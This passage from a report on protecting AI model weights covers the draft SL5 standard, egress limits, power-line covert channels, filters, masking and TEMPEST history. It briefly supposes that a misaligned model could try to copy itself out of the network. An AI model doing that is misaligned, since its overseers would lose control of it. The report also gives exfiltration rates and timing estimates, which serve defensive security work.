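Jaikaran and Benson also say that a passive attack can avoid placing a sensor near the target. That may be true of radio emissions, which they say an antenna can pick up from as far as a mile away in good conditions, but observing switching noise requires an instrument on the same stretch of wiring. In a secured data centre, that usually means getting a person or device into the building. Their memo relies on unclassified sources, and they note that little is known about how well attacks demonstrated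 in the laboratory work against real targets.

### A network built around the weights

In 2024 RAND, a US research organisation, published a scheme of security levels for protecting model weights. The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, is writing a standard for reaching that level. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, a budget of up to a billion dollars and years to work.

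The draft puts the development, training and internal use of protected models on a network with no outside connections. The network may span several sites, including offices, linked by encrypted lines. Each line has two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues call this network air-gapped, though some of its cables run outside its buildings. They list securing such long-distance lines against a state as an open question.

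Within the network, the weights stay in smaller isolated areas called weight enclaves. Each enclave occupies a single site and contains only the machines that need to read the weights, such as those that train or run the model. Only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed may run there, and researchers may not write and run code interactively. Ordinary malware would lack a valid signature. Thiergart and colleagues warn of a subtler risk, that an attacker could combine several approved operations to leak data, and say that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

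An air gap does not protect against the people who work behind it. *Securing the Stack*, a report by the American Security Project (2026), says that no federal rule requires background checks or security clearances for staff with access to AI data centres. It also cites industry surveys in which insiders caused five times as many breaches as outsiders, though such surveys may count honest mistakes as well as theft. The draft standard sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Only people cleared for the highest level may enter protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet staff well enough to guard against a state, and suggest that governments may have to help.

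The draft also treats an AI model as a possible insider, because a misaligned model might try to copy itself out of the network. It leaves measures specific to that threat for later versions, but the restrictions on the enclaves would apply to a model as well as to a human thief.

### How an egress limit works

An egress limit is a cap on how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief cannot have stolen more than that, however clever the attack. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap at the edge of each enclave, so that it holds even if malware takes over the computers inside undetected.

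They leave the size of the cap open, but simple arithmetic shows what it involves. If the theft of $n$ weights of $b$ bits each must take at least $T$ seconds, the outgoing rate can be no higher than

$$r = \frac{n\,b}{T}.$$

For a trillion 4-bit weights and ten years, the limit is about 12,700 bits a second, or 137 megabytes a day. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Rinberg and colleagues count about 17 bits per uncompressed token, so the limit would allow roughly 750 tokens a second. If each conversation needs 50 tokens a second, only about 15 people could use the model at once.

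Compression can fit more conversations within the limit. Rinberg and colleagues used a language model to predict each word of conversational text and sent only the information needed to correct the predictions. This shrank the text to about a tenth of its size without losing any of it, which would allow about 150 conversations instead of 15. In tests on mathematics and programming problems, asking the model for a shorter answer before compressing it roughly halved the size again.

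They also tried a more extreme method, in which a large model answers ten questions from a smaller model outside with only yes or no. Across eight tests, the small model then solved 7 to 72 per cent of the problems that it had got wrong at first but the large model could solve. On the easier tests, the small model usually did almost as well when it answered its own questions, so on those tests, much of the improvement came from checking its work rather than from the large model's knowledge.

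Earlier research suggests that an attacker could also compress a 4-bit model by a further factor of 4 to 25, which would cut the ten years to between five months and two and a half years. An operator therefore needs to set the cap based on the smallest useful copy of the model. An egress limit does little against someone who collects the model's answers and trains another model to imitate them, because the answers have to leave for the model to be useful.

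Large legitimate transfers have to leave an enclave by another route, and the draft requires staff to carry them on encrypted physical media. That brings back removable media, which attackers used in all the intrusions that ESET reviewed, but the draft also calls for physical safeguards. Two people would have to authorise operations on protected weights, and an operator could also inspect and record every drive.

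### The power line bypasses the network limit

A limit on a network link counts only the data that passes through it. A power cable enters the building elsewhere, so a signal on the mains never reaches the device that enforces the limit. If the network allows $r_n$ bits a second and the power line can carry $r_p$, a thief who could use both would get up to

$$r = r_n + r_p.$$

Rinberg and colleagues' principle still holds, but the total has to include every channel through which data can leave. If the network is limited to 12,700 bits a second, NoDE's 28.48 bits a second over the mains would add 0.2 per cent, and the 1,000 bits a second that PowerHammer achieved at a desktop's own power cable would add 8 per cent. A hidden transmitter sending one megabit a second, however, would carry about 79 times the network limit.

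The electrical design has to limit how much data can leak through a power cable, by weakening unwanted frequencies until the remaining signal can carry little data. An operator can't put a data counter on the cable, because it carries energy as well as any hidden signal. The draft SL5 standard has separate requirements for emanations and power conditioning.

### Hidden hardware and inspection

The requirement for signed code would also not stop a hidden transmitter, which does not need to run code on the cluster's processors. IAPS warns that attackers could tamper with cables, cooling equipment or power systems before installation. The American Security Project says that power distribution units, cooling controllers and building management systems come from a small group of vendors whose supply chains outsiders cannot easily examine. It lists Chinese-made circuit boards, optical transceivers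 and cooling parts among the components that American companies buy. Both reports describe an opportunity for tampering, but neither documents a case of a transmitter in an AI data centre's power system.

Thiergart and colleagues ask operators to inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, using X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. They also recommend buying from approved manufacturers and screening the people who develop critical components. But operators decide which components count as critical, and they could easily leave out a power supply because it processes no data, even though it connects the computers directly to the mains.

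Checking only a sample of components gives limited protection. The draft calls for operators to test a sample of AI chips before accepting them, to make sure that their security features work. A sample will usually reveal a fault that every chip shares, but it can easily miss one altered unit. Suppose a delivery contains 5,000 components and inspectors examine 100. If one component has been altered, they have a 2 per cent chance of finding it. If there are 50 such components, the chance of finding at least one rises to about

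$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{50} \approx 64\%.$$

This assumes that the inspectors recognise any tampering they see. A change inside a chip is far harder to catch than a component that visibly differs from its design drawings.

The draft requires AI chips in the enclaves to encrypt the data they send to one another, so a transmitter hidden in a cable would pick up only scrambled data. But a chip has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who alters the chip during manufacture could bypass all the other protections, so they want chipmakers to guard against tampering from the design stage.

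### Passwords and keys

Researchers who build slow covert channels usually expect them to carry small secrets. Lopes and Aranha suggest in *Platform-agnostic Low-intrusion Optical Data Exfiltration* that a storage device fitted with infrared lights could leak credentials, encryption keys or a short classified document. The experimental channel AirHopper sent 13 to 60 bytes a second to a phone up to seven metres away. SecurityWeek reports that its developers considered this enough to steal a password. An egress limit designed for weights does not protect such secrets, because a trillion weights stored at 4 bits each take up about 16 billion times as much space as a 256-bit key.

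A thief who has the key still needs the encrypted file, which is about as large as the original. If the only copy of the file stays inside the air gap, the key is of little use to someone outside. The key is far more useful if another copy of the file exists elsewhere, such as in a backup or on one of the encrypted drives that the draft SL5 standard permits between sites. Operators therefore need to know where every copy is and be able to replace any key they suspect was stolen.

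Hardware key storage makes the key harder to steal. The draft requires each AI chip in an enclave to keep its keys in a dedicated secure component. The chip uses a key internally to decrypt data, and the host computer that manages the chip cannot read the key, so malware on the host would have no key to send. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's joint paper on confidential inference describes a related approach, in which the processor isolates its memory and proves cryptographically which software it is running. The owner can then check the machine before trusting it with secrets.

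Isolating a chip from software does not stop a sensor beside it from measuring its power use, and such measurements have revealed keys in published experiments. Thiergart and colleagues say that the makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against, and that the memory protection in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends partly on the host processor. The draft calls for the AI chip to control that protection.

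Requiring two people to authorise sensitive operations limits the harm from one dishonest employee or one stolen password. The rule can be part of the cryptography. In the simplest version, a computer takes the key $K$, picks a random string of bits $A$ of the same length and calculates

$$B = K \oplus A,$$

where $\oplus$ flips each bit of $K$ wherever $A$ has a 1. One person keeps $A$ and the other keeps $B$. Either string alone looks random and reveals nothing about the key, but $A \oplus B$ gives back $K$. A thief would have to obtain both parts, or catch the key while the system is using it.

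### One-way links

A data diode is a link that can physically carry data in only one direction. A typical design has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light detector at the other, with nothing to send a reply. If the diode points into a protected system, software and data can enter, but malware cannot use the link to send anything out.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) bases a complete SL5 facility on such links. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses mathematical proofs to check that the connections between them behave as intended. It limits each component to the few functions it needs, which makes the proofs easier and leaves fewer places for flaws. RAND says operators could build these facilities today with proven technology.

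A data diode lets data travel in only one direction, but it does not limit the amount. A facility whose model answers outside questions still has to send the answers out, and an outgoing diode would carry stolen weights as readily as answers unless something else limited the data rate or checked the contents. A diode on a network link also has no effect on signals that leak through the power cable. Its main advantage over a firewall is that an attacker cannot reverse it with software, while a mistake in a firewall's settings can open a path in both directions.

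RAND's design is for running finished models, so it does not solve the harder problem of protecting a cluster that is still training a model. Training needs frequent software changes and large amounts of new data, whereas RAND's facilities have fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and acknowledges that these constraints make them unsuitable for many other uses.

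### The cost to research, and current practice

Under the draft SL5 standard, researchers would have to get experimental code tested and signed before running it on protected weights. Experiments that don't need direct access to the weights could run elsewhere on the network under looser rules, including those that AI models design and run themselves. Training one model across several sites may become impossible, because the sites normally exchange far more data than an enclave's egress limit would allow. As a speculative alternative, Thiergart and colleagues suggest that staff could carry training updates between sites once a day on encrypted drives.

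Strict security also affects how people work and live. In the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues say that keeping research ideas from the most capable states could require isolated sites, intensive vetting and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures might take years to prepare. Weights are easier to confine than ideas, so a developer protecting only its weights could leave many researchers outside the strictest areas.

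The SL5 Task Force wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so its draft describes a goal rather than current practice. OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief contributed to the draft, but it says this does not imply endorsement. Anthropic has published research on confidential inference, and two of the five researchers behind *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* work there. This research shows that Anthropic is interested in such defences, but not that it protects all its weights with them.

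Other evidence suggests that practice still falls well short of SL5. IAPS judges that the data centres now under construction are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, says that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own computers, including laptops, but expects this to become less common. Official guidance is also at an early stage: the US standards agency NIST released a first draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* in July 2026, which analyses the threats to AI data centres and the gaps in their security but offers only basic recommendations.

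## How well do filters, backup supplies, shielding and masking work?

The usual way to weaken unwanted signals on a power cable is a power-line filter, a circuit that passes mains current and holds back higher frequencies.

### How a filter weakens the ripple

A simple filter has an inductor in line with the current and a capacitor across the wires. The inductor's impedance rises with frequency, so it holds back the ripple. The capacitor's impedance falls with frequency, so it gives whatever ripple is left an easy path back to the machine. For an inductance $L$ and a capacitance $C$, the filter starts to work above roughly

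$$f_c = \frac{1}{2\pi\sqrt{LC}}.$$

With a 0.5-millihenry inductor and a 1-microfarad capacitor, $f_c$ is about 7 kHz. At 60 Hz the inductor's impedance is only 0.2 ohms, so the mains current passes almost freely. At 70 kHz the inductor's impedance is 220 ohms, while the capacitor's is about 2 ohms. If nothing else is connected, only about a hundredth of the ripple voltage gets through.

Engineers express this reduction, the attenuation, in decibels (dB):

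$$A = 20\log_{10}\frac{V_{\text{in}}}{V_{\text{out}}}.$$

A tenfold cut in amplitude is $20\log_{10}10 = 20$ dB, a hundredfold cut is 40 dB and a thousandfold cut is 60 dB. Power is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so 20 dB is also a hundredfold cut in power.

The data rate does not fall in the same proportion. By the Shannon–Hartley theorem, a signal with 100 times the power of the noise can carry at most about 6,700 bits a second over a bandwidth of 1,000 Hz. A 20 dB filter reduces the signal to the level of the noise and lowers the limit to 1,000 bits a second. Another 20 dB lowers it to 14. A filter therefore cuts the maximum data rate by a larger factor when the signal is already weak relative to the noise.

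### Impedance and resonance

Real wiring changes these figures. *Filter Designs for Switched Power Converters* (In Compliance Magazine) stresses that a filter's performance depends heavily on the impedances at both ends. The capacitor diverts ripple current only if it offers an easier path than the building's wiring. With a wiring impedance of 50 ohms, the 2-ohm capacitor in the example would leave about 5 per cent of the ripple current on the line, but at 0.5 ohms nearly all of it would stay there.

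A capacitor that works well elsewhere might achieve little on an AI data centre's busways because their impedance is low, though the ripple voltage there should be lower to begin with. On the machine's side, the inductor makes a large difference only if its impedance is high compared with the power supply's.

Manufacturers design most off-the-shelf filters for the standard impedance of a test laboratory, according to In Compliance Magazine, and engineers who buy one are often disappointed. Without damping, a filter can even strengthen noise near $f_c$, where its inductor and capacitor resonate. In the example, $f_c$ is 7 kHz, which is within the range that the PowerHammer malware uses. An operator needs to measure a filter where it is installed, at all the frequencies that matter.

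Some power supplies reduce their measured noise without a bigger filter by constantly varying their switching frequency. This spreads the noise over a wider range of frequencies, so a test instrument tuned to one narrow band picks up less of it. In Compliance Magazine cautions that a supply can pass the emission test this way and still disturb a television. For the same reason, passing the test is weak evidence that the supply hides its load.

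### What the passband lets through

Every power-line filter has a passband, the range of frequencies it lets through almost unweakened. The passband has to include the mains frequency, and any unwanted signal inside it also gets through. Currie (2023) explains in *Preserving Information Security at Data Centres* that filters against eavesdropping rest on the assumption that stray signals have high frequencies.

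Currie, a director of MPE, which makes such filters, gives industry benchmarks of 100 dB from 10 kHz to 10 GHz for a mains supply and 60 dB from 100 kHz to 1 GHz for a single piece of equipment. The starting frequency matters a great deal for the signals discussed here.

| Signal | Frequency | Equipment filter, 60 dB from 100 kHz | Mains supply filter, 100 dB from 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power swings during training | About 0.2 to 3 Hz | Passes | Passes |
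| PowerHammer malware | Below 24 kHz | No guaranteed reduction | Guaranteed reduction only above 10 kHz |
| Switching noise, including NoDE's signal | 40 to 150 kHz | Guaranteed reduction only above 100 kHz | Guaranteed reduction throughout |
| Hidden transmitter | Chosen by the attacker | Can use the passband | Can use the passband |

Attenuation of 100 dB would reduce a 1-millivolt ripple to 10 nanovolts, which ordinary noise on the wiring would hide. An operator that buys the equipment filter could get much less protection at 70 kHz, even though both products serve the same purpose. Guri and colleagues similarly point out that most ordinary interference filters target frequencies well above PowerHammer's.

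Moving the passband closer to the mains frequency requires larger components, because lowering $f_c$ tenfold means making $LC$ a hundred times larger. If the capacitor in the example grew from 1 to 100 microfarads, it would continuously draw about 9 amperes from a 240-volt, 60 Hz supply without doing any useful work. MIRI puts the practical limit at at least ten times the mains frequency, because a narrower passband would waste too much power.

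Even a normal filter for this purpose takes up space, loses some power as heat and leaks a little current to earth. MPE's largest filter is rated at 4,800 amperes. If that rating applies to each wire of a 480-volt three-phase supply, one filter can feed about 4 megawatts, and a 100-megawatt cluster would need about 25. Currie adds that many filters sit deep inside a building, where technicians cannot easily check or replace them, and that the capacitors are the parts most likely to fail.

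A filter protects only the wiring beyond it. If the operator installs one at the main electrical panel, the signal still reaches every socket on the machine's side of the filter. Guri and colleagues conclude that operators would need a filter at every outlet or inside every power supply to stop an attacker who has a sensor on the computer's own cable.

### NoDE and two plug-in defences

Shao and colleagues tested two inexpensive products against NoDE, their malware that sends data to another socket in the building. They plugged a Dell PowerEdge computer, which had sent data without errors in earlier tests, into a consumer filter sold for keeping appliance noise off household wiring. The filter made the ripple at the receiver more than ten times weaker but did not eliminate it. The researchers expect such a filter to shorten the malware's range, and recommend it as the best hardware defence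 they considered.

A reduction of just over 20 dB is much smaller than the mains benchmark of 100 dB, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Shao and colleagues measured a real signal in a building, while catalogue figures normally come from a test bench.

They also ran the computer from a CyberPower backup supply (UPS) rated at 600 volt-amperes, about enough for one or two desktops. Every bit still arrived correctly. This kind of UPS connects the computer straight to the mains and switches to its battery only when the mains fails, so the ripple can flow out along the same path that brings power in.

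A double-conversion UPS, which passes power through a rectifier and an inverter, should block the ripple far better, but Shao and colleagues did not test one. Testing this would require measuring the ripple on both sides of a large unit at several loads, and again in any energy-saving mode that bypasses the converters. The published power-line experiments include no such measurements.

### Slow changes pass through backup supplies

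A double-conversion UPS still draws more power when its load rises, unless its battery supplies the difference. *Rented Oscillations* (2026) describes a test of how far such changes travel. With permission, the researchers made some processors in one of the world's top 20 supercomputers work harder and then rest, once a second. The mains voltage in their laboratory, about a kilometre away on the same substation, began to rise and fall at the same rate.

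The change was only 0.2 volts from peak to trough. The researchers attributed this to the small share of the machine they controlled and to the batteries and flywheels that reportedly support it. They also knew exactly what pattern to look for, which makes a faint signal much easier to find than it would be if it came from the irregular demand of ordinary work.

The test shows that energy storage does not necessarily hide slow changes in demand, even from someone outside the site. A signal this slow can reveal a training schedule but is no use for stealing weights. Filters cannot hide these changes because they lie close to the mains frequency.

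### Hiding the signal with random work

Masking covers the signal with other signals without removing it. Shao and colleagues tried it in software, first with a program that started heavy calculations at random times. Once the program added more than 20 watts on average, over 30 per cent of NoDE's bits arrived wrong. The computer drew about 28 watts when idle, so the protection used extra power equal to roughly 70 per cent of the idle draw.

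Even with an error rate of 30 per cent, ideal error correction could recover about 12 per cent of the raw rate, or 3.4 bits a second, if the errors are random. Sending a model at that speed would take tens of thousands of years, but a 256-bit encryption key would take a little over a minute.

Their other program controlled the computer's total power. It chose a new random target between 35 and 85 watts every 40 milliseconds, measured the processor's power, then added calculations or slowed the processor to reach the target. When malware made the processor busier, the program could compensate. NoDE's receiver could no longer find even the known bits that mark the start of a message.

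This approach used less extra power than the purely random one, but it slowed some work. Training a small machine-learning model took longer, especially when the average target was low and the program often had to slow the processor. Below an average of 70 watts, the computer used less power than it normally did for the same task. Copying large files took about as long as before, and the researchers noticed no effect on word processing or web browsing.

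The result comes from a single small computer and one way of sending data. On an AI cluster, the same method would slow expensive GPUs at random or give them useless work. Slowing one GPU could delay all the others working on the same training run. The program also runs on the machine it protects, so malware that gained control of the operating system could switch it off.

Guri and colleagues consider a separate device that would put random loads on the building's wiring. The device could hide the signal from a sensor at the electrical panel, but not from one on the computer's own cable. They also doubt that defenders could detect the attack reliably. Hidden signals are hard to recognise on noisy wiring, and software that looks for suspicious processor use would raise many false alarms, because many legitimate programs also use the processor heavily.

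### The wartime discovery

The US government has dealt with leaking signals since the Second World War. *TEMPEST*, a 1972 internal history that the National Security Agency declassified in 2007, describes how the problem was discovered. The US Army and Navy encrypted teletypewriter messages with a mixing device made by Bell Telephone. A researcher testing one in a Bell laboratory noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the room showed a spike each time the machine advanced. He could read the unencrypted message from these spikes.

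The Army's Signal Corps doubted that this would work outside a laboratory. Bell placed engineers in a New York building across the street from a Signal Corps cipher centre, about 80 feet (24 metres) away. They recorded signals for an hour, and three or four hours later they had recovered about 75 per cent of the text.

Bell proposed shielding the machine, filtering its power and signal lines, and masking its signals with others. Bell built a shielded and filtered version, but the casing trapped heat and made maintenance very difficult. The Signal Corps turned it down, and commanders instead had to control an area about 100 feet across around each cipher centre.

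In 1951 the CIA rediscovered the leak and read messages a quarter of a mile (400 metres) along a signal line. Engineers fitted filters to the power and signal lines, and according to NSA these worked "pretty well" against conducted signals. Radio emissions continued, so stations had to control the area within 200 feet, run at least ten teletypewriters at once or obtain a waiver. The 200-foot figure was chosen because most stations could not control a larger area, and nobody had measured whether it was a safe distance.

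Rotor cipher machines leaked in another way, closer to the modern power-line problem. The voltage on their power lines varied with the number of rotors moving, so the load carried information. Engineers tried different batteries and motor generators, in which a mains-powered motor turns a separate generator, but none was very successful. NSA does not explain why. The failure is a reason to test a UPS before relying on it, although equipment from the 1950s is a poor guide to modern converters.

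Another attempt made all of a teletypewriter's relays switch at the same moment, so that each character produced one spike instead of five. The spike's height still depended on the character, and analysts could read it quickly. Combining five signals did not hide them, but an AI chip's power use combines vastly more operations, which is one reason the wartime success does not imply that weights would leak in the same way.

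### Masking in a modern data centre

In their memo for Senator Ron Wyden, Jaikaran and Benson list distance, shielding, masking and filtering as the main methods the US government has used since the war. They point out that large cloud data centres get some of this protection by accident, because many machines run at once and mask one another, and the buildings usually stand some way from the public.

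This accidental masking does little to hide a large training run, because the GPUs' power rises and falls together. Ten teletypewriters would have masked one another much better if each had sent a different message than if all had sent the same one.

The memo also mentions computing on data while it stays encrypted, which would protect weights even during calculation but needs much more processing.

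Jaikaran and Benson found no uniform US government policy on these leaks, and the technical limits for equipment are not public. Outsiders can therefore learn the recommended methods, but not how much protection officials consider enough.

### Why a shielded room needs filtered cables

The draft SL5 standard applies TEMPEST methods to AI. Thiergart and colleagues want protected models kept inside "Red Zones", areas enclosed by a continuous barrier of walls, floor and ceiling. The zones need shielding against radio signals and may contain no wireless devices. Dedicated power conditioning has to prevent anyone from analysing the power line. Machines that process protected weights also need shielded rack enclosures that meet the NSA 94-106 specification.

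A metal shield around the room does not stop the ripple on its own, because the ripple travels out along the copper of the power cable. The cable also acts as an antenna that can pick up radio signals inside the room, including those from equipment it does not power, and carry them through the wall. Currie considers this a more serious threat than direct radio emission, because a cable can take the signal far beyond the building. He recommends filters where cables cross the boundary, built so that a signal cannot bypass the filter and rejoin the cable outside.

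Other conductors that cross the boundary also need attention, including telephone lines and building-management wires. MIRI adds metal cooling pipes and the water inside them, and suggests connecting both the pipes and the water to the grounded enclosure. Optical fibre does not conduct electricity, so replacing copper data cables with fibre removes this problem for network links, but fibre cannot replace a power cable.

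Shielding ratings give little information about conducted noise. MIRI reports that some enclosures designed to the NSA specification reduce radio signals by 100 dB between 100 MHz and 10 GHz. The bottom of that range is more than a thousand times the frequency of a typical server's switching noise. An enclosure could achieve the 100 dB reduction and still let the ripple escape through an unfiltered cable.

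The draft's rules on emanations don't specify how much the power conditioning must attenuate signals, or over what frequency range. They refer to TEMPEST/1-92, a 1992 US standard that the government has released only in part. A transcription by Cryptome (1999) lists a section on conduction limits for "BLACK" lines, meaning wiring that should carry no secrets, but the neighbouring headings are blanked out. A developer would probably need a government agency's help to know whether its filters were good enough.

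### Adding noise inside the passband

MIRI, which has proposed a way to deal with the frequencies that filters let through, notes in its May 2026 survey that commercial TEMPEST-grade filters typically leave a passband of several kilohertz. The survey calculates that with a 10 kHz passband, one cable can carry up to 10,000 bits a second if the signal is as strong as the noise, and up to about 67,000 if the signal has 100 times the power of the noise.

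In MIRI's example, a group of eight NVIDIA racks has 64 power cables, which together could carry 640,000 to 4.3 million bits a second. At those rates, a trillion weights at 4 bits each could be sent out in 11 to 72 days. These are theoretical limits for hidden transmitters on every cable, far above the rates that published malware has achieved by varying a processor's load. A good filter alone may therefore not stop planted hardware.

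MIRI's answer is a device that puts random noise on each cable and listens at the same time. The device knows exactly what noise it has added, so it can subtract it from its own measurements and look for anything suspicious. A thief cannot subtract the noise without knowing it. The most data that can leave through a passband of width $B$ is then

$$C \le B\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{aP}{J}\right),$$

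where $P$ is the strongest signal that a transmitter can send without being noticed, $a$ is the fraction of its power that the filter lets through, and $J$ is the power of the added noise. If $J$ is 144 times $aP$, the limit is 1 per cent of $B$, or 100 bits a second for a 10 kHz passband.

MIRI expects the method to lower the limit to tens of bits a second per cable. At 50 bits a second each, all 64 cables together could carry 3,200 bits a second, and the trillion-weight file would take about 40 years to send. But the rates add up across a site. A cluster of 1,000 racks has 125 groups of 64 cables, and transmitters on all 8,000 cables could send the file in about four months. Planting that many transmitters without discovery would be extremely hard, but an operator should still set the limit for the whole site.

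Nobody has tested this design on an AI cluster. The subtraction works in ordinary radios, where one demonstration removed 39 dB of the added noise, but a device for high-voltage cables would need different electronics. The survey took three weeks. MIRI recommends building a prototype and having experts try to defeat it.

The survey also addresses a different problem from theft, because MIRI wants inspectors to be able to check that a data centre's owner is obeying an international agreement on AI. An owner who cheats loses if inspectors catch them even once, whereas a thief who has already copied the weights may not care about being discovered later. MIRI also accepts leaks of a few kilobits a second, because they are too slow to be of much use for secret AI work, but a leak of 5 kilobits a second could carry a 256-bit key in a twentieth of a second.

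Protecting weights is easier in one respect, because the owner wants the defences to work. Inspectors therefore don't have to suspect the organisation that runs the building, though individual employees may still be a risk.

### Cost and the dispute over existing buildings

MIRI estimates that the parts for its full set of defences would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for eight racks. At $4 million a rack, that is 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the racks' price. For 1,000 racks, the parts would cost $4 million to $19 million.

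The cost range is wide mainly because of the power filters. Manufacturers now build most of them to order and largely by hand, so MIRI had to guess what mass production would cost. For its lower figure, it added up the cost of a filter's main components and doubled the total to cover assembly and testing. The estimate leaves out guards and inspections, which could cost far more than the parts. Taking apart ten racks to look for hidden hardware could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of equipment.

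MIRI concludes that operators could add these defences to existing data centres, but Harris and Harris, in their report on a US superintelligence project, argue that existing facilities cannot be retrofitted to meet suitable TEMPEST standards. They say designers have to plan from the start for measures such as shielding, control zones and the distance between air ducts and sensitive equipment. Several security specialists told them that reaching SL5 would almost certainly require new buildings.

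Part of the disagreement comes from different goals. MIRI tolerates a small leak and relies on frequent inspections, while Harris and Harris want protection against the most capable states. Neither side has tested its position on a large AI site, and part of Harris and Harris's evidence is redacted.

Some defences are probably easier to add to an existing building than others. An operator can add filters, rack enclosures and noise devices if the building has room for them. If the racks have spare power feeds, technicians might be able to install filters on one feed at a time without stopping the computers. An operator cannot move a building farther from a public road, and building a continuous metal barrier around a working data hall would be very disruptive. Thiergart and colleagues, whose position is close to that of Harris and Harris, want designers to build TEMPEST measures into new facilities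 as far as practicable, and warn that developers cannot add the slowest parts of SL5 at short notice.

### A request for a federal review

In a letter dated 4 March 2026, published by US Senator Ron Wyden's office (2026), Wyden and Representative Shontel Brown asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, to investigate surveillance through emanations. They asked how large the threat is, how well the government protects its own information, and what more it could safely tell the public. They also asked what it would cost manufacturers to build countermeasures into phones, computers and accessories, and whether the law should require them.

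GAO last examined the subject in 1986, when it reviewed the Defense Department's TEMPEST programme and recommended clearer policies. Jaikaran and Benson found no sign in the unclassified report that GAO had assessed whether the countermeasures worked. Wyden and Brown's questions about products concern consumer electronics, not AI data centres, but the two lawmakers warn that adversaries could use the same methods to steal strategically important technology from American companies.
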